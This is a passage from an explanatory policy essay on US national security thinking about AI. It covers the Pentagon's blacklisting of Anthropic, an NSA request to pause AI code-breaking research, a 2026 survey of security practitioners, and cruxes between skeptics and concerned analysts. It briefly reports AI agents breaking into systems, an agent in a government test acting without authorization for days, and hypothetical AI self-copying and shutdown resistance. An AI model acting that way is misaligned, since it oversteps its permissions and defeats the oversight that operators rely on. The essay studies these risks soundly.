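The two rulings concern different laws, so one designation can be upheld even if the other is struck down. The surviving designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American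 companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a tool whose supplier might block its use during an operation, and elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the country fights. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else. The designation went further and, by Anthropic's account, cost the company billions of dollars in business.

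Excluding Anthropic was also an odd way to compete with China. The company's restrictions limited two uses of its models and did not slow their development. The Pentagon gave up some of the best American AI for every other purpose, including logistics, translation and cyber defense. Hawks can answer that giving in would have encouraged other suppliers to set conditions, which might have done more harm in the long run. But that argument is about who controls military AI, and it does not depend on China's AI capabilities.

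### A new name for AI

While the courts considered the designation, Trump grew more enthusiastic about the technology. In his September speech at the United Nations, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China. He also announced that the US government would stop calling the technology "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. In an online poll of his followers, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

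Trump signed the executive order on September 29, after a White House summit with technology executives. Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and four other technology leaders also signed what *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes as a separate accord. One of them was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had lost in the appeals court four days earlier.

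The order requires federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It covers everything that American law already defines as artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations to meet goals set by people. A program that recommends films could count as "Super Intelligence". The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

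This makes the hawks' first premise harder to judge. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" is a strong claim about superintelligence in the usual sense, but if the term covers everything from film recommendations to drones, there is nothing in particular to win. An official who switches between the two meanings can make ordinary competition sound like a contest for world domination.

The change is incomplete. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on federal websites. Even with the grand name, Trump expressed caution on December 4, saying the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

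### The NSA asks for restraint

By then, part of his government was already being careful. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography after their models made unexpectedly fast progress at finding weaknesses in it. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days later, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that Google had been asked too. Its anonymous sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

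In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement on December 5 announced no pause, though the companies said they were restricting customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how such research should proceed.

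The agency's reasons matter more to the hawks' argument than the exact terms of the pause. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. On that view, racing ahead could help China, because its spies would collect the results of American companies' difficult research. Arbel and Tokson describe the same danger when they say that AI knowledge leaks.

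The NSA wanted to keep a particular discovery secret, and it has its own interest in knowing about weaknesses it could exploit. This does not necessarily mean it has become worried about AI in general. Reuters' sources say it is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings, along with security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work. A hawk can, without contradiction, support government-directed restraint on a single subject and oppose a general slowdown.

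But the hawk then has to give up the claim that slowing American research always helps China. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the government was privately running something like a licensing system while publicly attacking safety rules. The public can't tell how much time the reviews take or what standards they apply, so they are harder to evaluate than the open rules that hawks oppose.

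The pause might still be a mistake. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers find the same weaknesses independently, a pause gives them time to exploit the flaws before Americans understand them. The United States also tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs in the 1990s, and ultimately failed.

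## What 111 national security practitioners said in 2026

Many people who have worked in the Pentagon and other security agencies want limits like the ones that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic. In the 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 56% of respondents wanted to rule out AI that kills without human authorization, and 52% wanted to rule out using AI for mass surveillance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked them when AGI would arrive and whether people would lose control of AI. Most respondents expected AGI much sooner than the skeptics do.

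### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. IST recruited people through its professional contacts and asked them to suggest others, so this was a convenience sample that was not meant to represent the whole profession. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered each person $150, and 16 people answered in interviews.

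Of the 111 practitioners, 87% work or have worked for the US government. The median service in that group is ten years, and nearly half have served in the Defense Department. The respondents include former under secretaries and retired generals. They also know far more about AI than most officials do. About 93% have worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs.

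The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The institute also hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, advised on the questions, and two of the four authors work there.

### When they expect AGI

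Each respondent gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median date for a 50% chance was 2032. About 63% of respondents chose that year or earlier, and 80% chose 2035 or earlier. The median date for a 90% chance was 2040, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

Lindsay's stricter definition of AGI explains little of the gap between these dates and his near-zero estimate for the years to 2041. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, but twenty respondents said AI would never get from AGI to superintelligence. If the median leaves out those twenty, including them would make it later.

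Seventeen respondents, about one in seven, gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date. IST kept their middle dates and dropped the other two. These errors suggest that some of these experts were not used to expressing their views as probabilities, so their other percentages may be unreliable too.

A broader group was less likely to expect AGI. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries, conducted in November and December 2025. About 58% expected AGI by 2036, under a similar definition. IST's respondents may have been more confident because they work on AI, or because they answered about six months later, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington. The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

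Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters and take this as a sign of how far AI has advanced. But people who work on AI policy have probably read those forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had reached their dates independently.

### What they fear

When IST asked for the top three threats that AI poses to American security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Only 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. This is what one would expect from a profession trained to think about enemies. Even so, the respondents thought a loss of control was a serious possibility:

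| Outcome | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median probability 33% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance, and 26% gave at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than a 1% chance |

The median probability that respondents gave for AI escaping human control was 33%, so at least half gave that figure or a lower one. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, misreports the 33% as the share of respondents who expected it to happen.

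In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That might describe the quarter of respondents who gave a probability of 75% or more, but another quarter gave 15% or less. The title of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, is a safer summary, since 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher.

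### The 61% headline

IST's most quoted result is that 61% of respondents estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe to be at or above the highest level they would accept. IST asked them for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and, separately, how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. The idea of comparing the two comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

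Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Their answers were ranges, such as 1% to 5%, and the percentages imply these numbers of people:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% therefore represents 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. If the other 55 respondents had answered both questions, the share of the whole sample could have been from 31% to 80%. The press release gives the 61% without mentioning that it comes from 56 people.

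Only 25 people clearly put the risk above their own limit. Someone who chose 1% to 5% for both answers might have meant a 2% risk and a 4% limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues title one chart "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold", but 45% is not a majority.

Many respondents also set low limits on acceptable risk. About 35% would accept only a risk below 1%, so even an estimate of 1% exceeded their limit. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. About 24% were too uncertain to set a limit.

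The two answers also measure somewhat different things. The estimate covers AI built by anyone, including China, but the limit concerns the risk worth taking to lead in AI. A respondent could think the total risk is too high and still believe that American leadership reduces it. This may help explain why respondents did not favor stopping. When IST asked them to choose between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. But only 10% wanted developers to prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, which are roughly what companies pursuing AGI are trying to build.

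### Losing control without going extinct

A typical respondent gave a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but less than a 1% chance that it would cause extinction within fifty. The longer period makes the gap harder to explain, because any extinction that followed an early loss of control would probably happen within the fifty years. Someone who gave both answers must think that fewer than about 3% of such losses of control would lead to extinction in that period.

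That is reasonable if "outside human control" covers small failures. In July, an AI agent in a British government test carried out unauthorized activity for three days before anyone stopped it. Some respondents may have counted such incidents, while others may have imagined AI that nobody could ever stop. The press release describes the second case, in which there is "no way to regain" control. These different readings would also help explain why the answers clustered near both ends of the scale.

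Respondents doubted that people could easily recover from even a limited failure. In an optional cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, IST asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope. Only 28% were somewhat confident and nobody was highly confident, while 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

A chain of estimates shows how the typical answers can fit together. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that people lose control of AI, a one-in-ten chance that this kills more than 10 million people, and a one-in-ten chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone:

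1/3 × 1/10 ≈ 3.3% (catastrophe)

1/3 × 1/10 × 1/10 ≈ 0.33% (extinction)

RAND found that it would be very hard for AI to kill every human, which supports a low estimate for the last step. The catastrophe estimate could be higher than 3.3%, because terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon without anyone losing control of the AI.

In other surveys, the answer depends heavily on the size of the harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June, while IST's survey was open. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people, 80 times the number in IST's question), the median was 1% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

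Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These results sound much more alarming than IST's partly because the researchers counted any event that cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which could include a cyberattack that killed nobody.

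### Respondents who reject the frame

Some respondents objected to planning around AGI at all. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another thought the government could improve its use of AI without deciding whether AGI was likely, much as Horowitz and Kahn argue. Others shared Lindsay's suspicion that companies change the definition of AGI to attract investment.

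This group was a minority, but its size is unclear because the written comments were optional. Not everyone in it was relaxed about AI. One respondent thought people were greatly overestimating the returns from current AI while greatly underestimating its risks.

Respondents also disagreed about whether national security leaders expect too much of AI or too little. The most common complaint was that officials do not grasp how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. But another said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to put into military equipment. The same official could make both mistakes, trusting today's chatbots too much while being unprepared for better models.

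Cybersecurity Dive treated the government's inability to check vendors' claims as one of the main findings. That inability makes it easier for officials to make the mistake of either believing all of a company's promises or dismissing them all as marketing.

### What the survey says about everyone else

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy has less reason to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. This probably makes the results more alarming than the views of the whole community, although skeptics who work on AI policy could also have received invitations.

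Another survey shows how much results can depend on who responds. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations and of a network of similar institutes. They collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, mostly from North America. Asked who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, 46% of respondents expected only two or three actors, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only two or three, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. A larger share of younger respondents could therefore have reversed the majority.

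The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) did not invent its headline comparison after seeing the answers. *AI Risk Barometer*, the page that launched the project, already listed loss of control and policymakers' willingness to accept risk among its subjects. The sponsor's views are still a reason for caution. The page also says that AI "is advancing faster than our ability to govern it", so anyone who read it before taking the survey knew what the organizers thought.

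Asking about a danger can also make it seem more likely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, raised this objection to an earlier survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Half of the AI researchers in that survey gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The objection applies to IST's questions too, but most of its respondents put extinction below 1%, so the wording did not lead them to give a high number.

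The survey is good evidence that belief in AGI by the early 2030s is common among American national security practitioners who work on AI, not only in Silicon Valley. It can't show what most military officers or intelligence analysts think, and it provides little evidence about allied governments because every respondent was based in the United States. It also isn't strong evidence that AGI will arrive by 2032, because experience in government does not make someone good at forecasting technology.

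The results may also be out of date. IST closed the survey six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and the British government reported their own incidents soon afterward. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that these incidents all happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the answers. Some of Anthropic's break-ins actually dated from January, but respondents could not have known about them. The later disclosures probably made many of them more worried about losing control, and the mathematical proofs and METR's report that autumn may have led them to expect AGI sooner. The 111 respondents were probably more worried in the spring than the community as a whole, and they would probably be even more worried in December.

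## The questions that divide the two camps

Surveys can measure how far apart people are on AI risk, but they rarely show what would bring them closer. To find that out, researchers look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion. Suppose a couple disagree about buying a house. If the reluctant one fears that the roof leaks, an inspection could end the argument, but arguing about the roof won't help if the real objection is the neighborhood.

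### An organized search for cruxes

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, describes a project in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

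The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The institute did not choose any of these people as security analysts. Skill at forecasting is different from knowing how armies buy equipment or how governments behave in a crisis, so the project is more useful here for its method than for its numbers.

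For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The staff turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four that took about an hour each.

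Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, explain how they measured a crux. A good one has to be capable of changing someone's mind and reasonably likely to do so. They give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to what she believes now:

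0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

The same rule limits how much a skeptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

### How little the groups moved

| Median answer | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
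| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Debate explains even less of the change in estimates than the table suggests. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

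Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Such stubbornness is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors, a major factor in RAND's study of extinction, explains only part of the gap. The groups still disagreed widely about how likely a disaster was that would leave up to 40% of humanity alive. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

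Skeptics thought human extinction would require an unlikely series of events, while concerned participants thought the same was true of survival. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history and so had more to explain. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

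### Which questions mattered

The most useful question was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, the answer to this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than the answer to any other.

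Even so, learning whether evaluators find these abilities would not reduce the disagreement by much. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, Blake and Yael, who began 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If evaluators did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Across both possibilities, the expected gap shrinks by only about 1.2 points, or a twentieth.

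Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Skeptics would take notice if superforecasters became much more worried. Concerned participants would take notice if leading safety researchers became much less worried, but that would not change the median skeptic's view at all.

Some popular topics mattered little. Faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests before release would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems by 2030 than concerned participants did (20% against 10%), and neither group expected this to change its view of the danger much. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence about what AI can do, but these answers suggest that they won't settle the argument about extinction.

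The participants may also have misjudged how they would react. They considered a scenario in which AI causes two deadly events by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after about an hour, lower than the estimate they had started with. One participant went as high as 90% and another as low as 6%.

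The dispute among security analysts has cruxes of its own, and evidence on some of them could arrive well before 2030.

### Can AI research automate itself?

Skeptical security analysts expect chip and electricity shortages and slow experiments to limit any process in which AI improves AI. Concerned analysts think the recent speedup at Anthropic may be the start of such a process, with each improvement speeding up the next.

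Nearly everyone in the 2023 project agreed that it would be a bad sign if AI created and deployed new AI software by itself. The median skeptic put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 2%, and the median concerned participant put it at 10%. If it happened, the skeptics' estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would roughly double to 0.2%. The concerned group's estimate would be 30% if it happened and 21% if it did not.

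The participants also considered whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in a major field might fall a hundredfold within one month. Such a drop would be hard to explain unless AI was finding the improvements, so it would strongly support the concerned analysts' view.

One test is whether a company's research keeps accelerating after its supply of chips for experiments stops growing. If it does, AI is probably driving the progress; otherwise, the skeptics' explanation looks better. To run this test, outsiders would need figures that companies usually keep secret.

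### Does general ability remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

Mallaby thinks office politics and legal liability will slow adoption no matter how capable the model is. Aschenbrenner expects a sufficiently general AI to join an organization as easily as a new employee does.

The skeptics in the 2023 project leaned heavily toward Mallaby's view. They thought AI would probably surpass people in nearly all cognitive fields by 2100, but expected humans to remain the main force shaping the future for another 350 years. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to replace them, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

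The time organizations take to trust each new generation of AI with real work is a better measure than user numbers, which can't settle this question. If hospitals and military headquarters put the models of 2028 into routine use much faster than those of 2025, under the same rules, that would suggest that greater ability removes obstacles to adoption. If certification and approval take just as long for the better models, the skeptics are right.

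### Does a threat require hostile intent?

Security analysts usually ask both what an adversary can do and what it wants. Britain's nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, for example, but nobody in Washington plans for a British attack. Many skeptics apply the same test to AI. The skeptical group in the 2023 project saw too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause human extinction starts with having that objective.

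Concerned analysts think an AI system's capabilities can be enough to make it dangerous, even if it has no intent to cause harm. They also argue that systems with very different goals could become dangerous in the same way, by seeking resources and resisting being switched off, because both would help them reach almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

The break-ins of 2026 support the concerned analysts on limited harm, since the agents showed no sign of hostility. The incidents don't establish that the same carelessness could lead to extinction.

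Laboratory demonstrations may not change many minds. The 2023 participants forecast whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing such intermediate goals. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the skeptics 14%, but the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk whether or not it happened. One participant said such behavior was not very difficult to demonstrate.

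An agent that gathered computing power or resisted shutdown during ordinary work, without anyone telling it to, would be much better evidence for the concerned analysts. Years of heavy use of capable agents without any such case would favor the skeptics, if someone was monitoring the agents closely enough to notice.

### Will reliable warning come first?

Skeptics often assume that people will see a serious danger in time to deal with it. In the 2026 survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system. They split evenly, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical, and only 5% were very confident. But the question was about signs that such a system was coming, and someone could expect those without expecting any warning of a disaster.

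Some losses of control might also happen too gradually to cause alarm. One respondent feared that officials would not fully understand what they had handed over to AI, which backups it had eliminated, or which human skills had weakened.

Investigators can test the skeptics' assumption by comparing when dangerous behavior began with when somebody noticed it, and by checking whether evaluators had identified an ability before it caused an accident. Some incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for days or months, which is not reassuring. If people notice later incidents within minutes, the skeptics' confidence will be easier to justify.

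A warning also has to lead to action. Several respondents said the government has no framework for acting on signs that people are losing control of AI. This may help explain why the concerned group's forecasts about deadly accidents varied so much. Such accidents would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into controlling it.

### Is AGI a useful idea for planners?

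The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry experts at the US Capitol, where speakers defined AGI differently. One defined it as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another had in mind "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war. A third meant a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research.

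A government would prepare for the first of these three things with economic policy, for the second with better ways to verify intelligence, and for the third with close monitoring of AI companies. Skeptics therefore think planners should drop the word and name the ability that worries them.

Concerned analysts can reply that a list of separate abilities leaves out what one system could do by combining them. An AI that can write software, plan for months and deceive people could do things that three specialized systems could not.

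The order in which AI systems gain abilities will help decide which camp is right. So far progress has been uneven, with mathematics far ahead of ordinary office research. If that continues, planning for each ability separately will probably be enough. But if one system gains most of the missing abilities within a few months, planners who considered them one at a time will have missed the main problem.

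### Choosing before the answers arrive

Officials have to set budgets before anyone can settle these questions. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders should prepare whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. The essay, which RAND reposted from *Foreign Affairs*, is milder than its title. Chorev and Predd ask leaders to weigh rival strategies "with humility and caution" and to be ready to change plans, possibly within the current presidential term.

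Chorev and Predd draw on three cases in which events overturned a president's plans: the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest scenarios.

The cases are a good argument for contingency planning, but they leave out dangers that never arrived. In the late 1950s, for example, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to close a gap that did not exist.

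Skeptics can also object that preparing for AGI takes money and attention away from more certain needs. Horowitz and Kahn make the same argument about racing to build AGI. Few officials understand AI well, and the time they spend on a distant scenario leaves them less time to make current military AI reliable.

An invented example can show how much this objection matters. Suppose AI might cause a loss of 100, in whatever units a government uses to compare costs. Preparation costs 1 and averts 30% of the loss, while a pause in development costs 20 and averts 60%. Each is worth doing if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

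| Chance of the loss | Net gain from preparation | Net gain from a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 60 − 20 = −17 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 30 − 1 = 14 | 0.50 × 60 − 20 = 10 |

At 5%, only preparation is worth taking. At 50%, each measure is worth taking on its own, and a government might want both. If preparation has already reduced the expected loss from 50 to 35, a pause that averts 60% of the rest would save another 21 and cost 20, so it is only just worth adding.

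The chance at which a measure breaks even is its cost divided by the loss it could avert. That is 1/30, or 3.3%, for preparation and 20/60, or 33%, for a pause. Two people who put the danger at 5% and 30% would therefore make the same decisions, however fiercely they argued about the probability. They would disagree about what to do only if they also disputed the costs or the size of the loss:

| What someone might argue | Preparation breaks even at | A pause breaks even at |
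|---|---|---|
| The original figures are right | 3.3% | 33% |
| Preparation costs 4, because it diverts scarce experts | 13% | 33% |
| A pause costs 50, because China would take the lead | 3.3% | 83% |
| A pause costs 5, because China would join it | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| The loss is 1,000, because it includes extinction | 0.33% | 3.3% |

With the skeptics' figure of 4, preparation is no longer worth its cost at a 5% chance. But the real cost is lower than the budget if the same testing laboratory can also find faults in the chatbots that soldiers already use, since that work would be useful even if AGI never came.

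One skeptic in the 2023 project said a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". If the loss is 1,000, that is true of preparation, which is worthwhile at both probabilities, but not of a pause, which is worthwhile at 25% but not at 1%.

The example also assumes that officials can put a number on the danger. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. It describes a die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure would hide how little anyone knows about those three sides.

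An official could use a range in the same way. If the chance of the loss is between 5% and 50%, preparation is worthwhile throughout the range on the original figures. A pause is worthwhile only in the upper part, so the official would need to know more before choosing a pause.

Reliable warning would make a pause much more attractive, because the government could wait and pause only if warned. Suppose the chance of the loss is 5%, a warning always comes when the danger is real, and a false alarm occurs 5% of the time when it is not. The government would then pause about 10% of the time, at an expected cost of 1.95, and avert an expected loss of 3. Waiting for a warning would therefore produce an expected net gain of about 1, whereas pausing immediately would produce an expected net loss of 17.

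If warning comes in only half of the dangerous cases, the gain falls to 0.05, which is practically nothing. The calculation also assumes that a pause works as well after the warning as before, which requires a government that has already decided who can order a pause and how to enforce it. A skeptic who wants to wait for evidence therefore has a reason to support some preparation now.

### What both camps can accept

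Some participants at the Capitol meeting expected AGI within a decade, while others thought the idea too distant or incoherent to deserve sustained attention. They still broadly agreed that increasingly capable and independent AI could pose serious risks, whether or not it reached a particular milestone.

They shared several of the skeptics' views. They doubted that a government-run Manhattan Project would work, because private companies in many countries were developing AI fairly openly. They also warned against treating competition with China as a simple race to AGI. Several thought companies were driving the race and governments were mostly reacting.

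The Federation of American Scientists used the discussion to draw up a list of options. Participants called such steps "no-regrets" actions, meaning that they would be useful whether AGI came soon or not at all:

- **Name the abilities that matter.** Agencies would watch for AI that can automate much of research, work independently for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.
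- **Test AI independently.** The government would have its own experts to check what a system can do and how it fails.
- **Practice for emergencies.** Exercises would cover terrorists using AI, loss of control, and crises in which AI speeds up escalation.
- **Share information.** Companies would have a secure way to report incidents without fearing unclear or punitive responses.
- **Coordinate.** A central office, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would combine intelligence and planning from different agencies. Allies in the chip supply chain would consult one another.

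Testing has the widest appeal. Skeptics want it because armed forces keep buying systems that don't work as promised, and concerned analysts want it because a model might deceive its users. Competition hawks can support it too if it doesn't delay development.

The meeting is limited evidence of agreement. The Future of Life Institute, which also supported the 2026 survey, funded the meeting and helped organize it, so the guests may have been more worried than a typical group of security analysts. They met under a rule that kept individual remarks anonymous, and nobody had to endorse the list.

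The term "no-regrets" is also an overstatement, because every item needs staff and money. A central office could take the few officials who understand AI away from the agencies trying to use it, which is the diversion skeptics object to. An agency could begin by testing systems it already plans to buy, then add emergency exercises with existing staff, which would cost much less than a new office.
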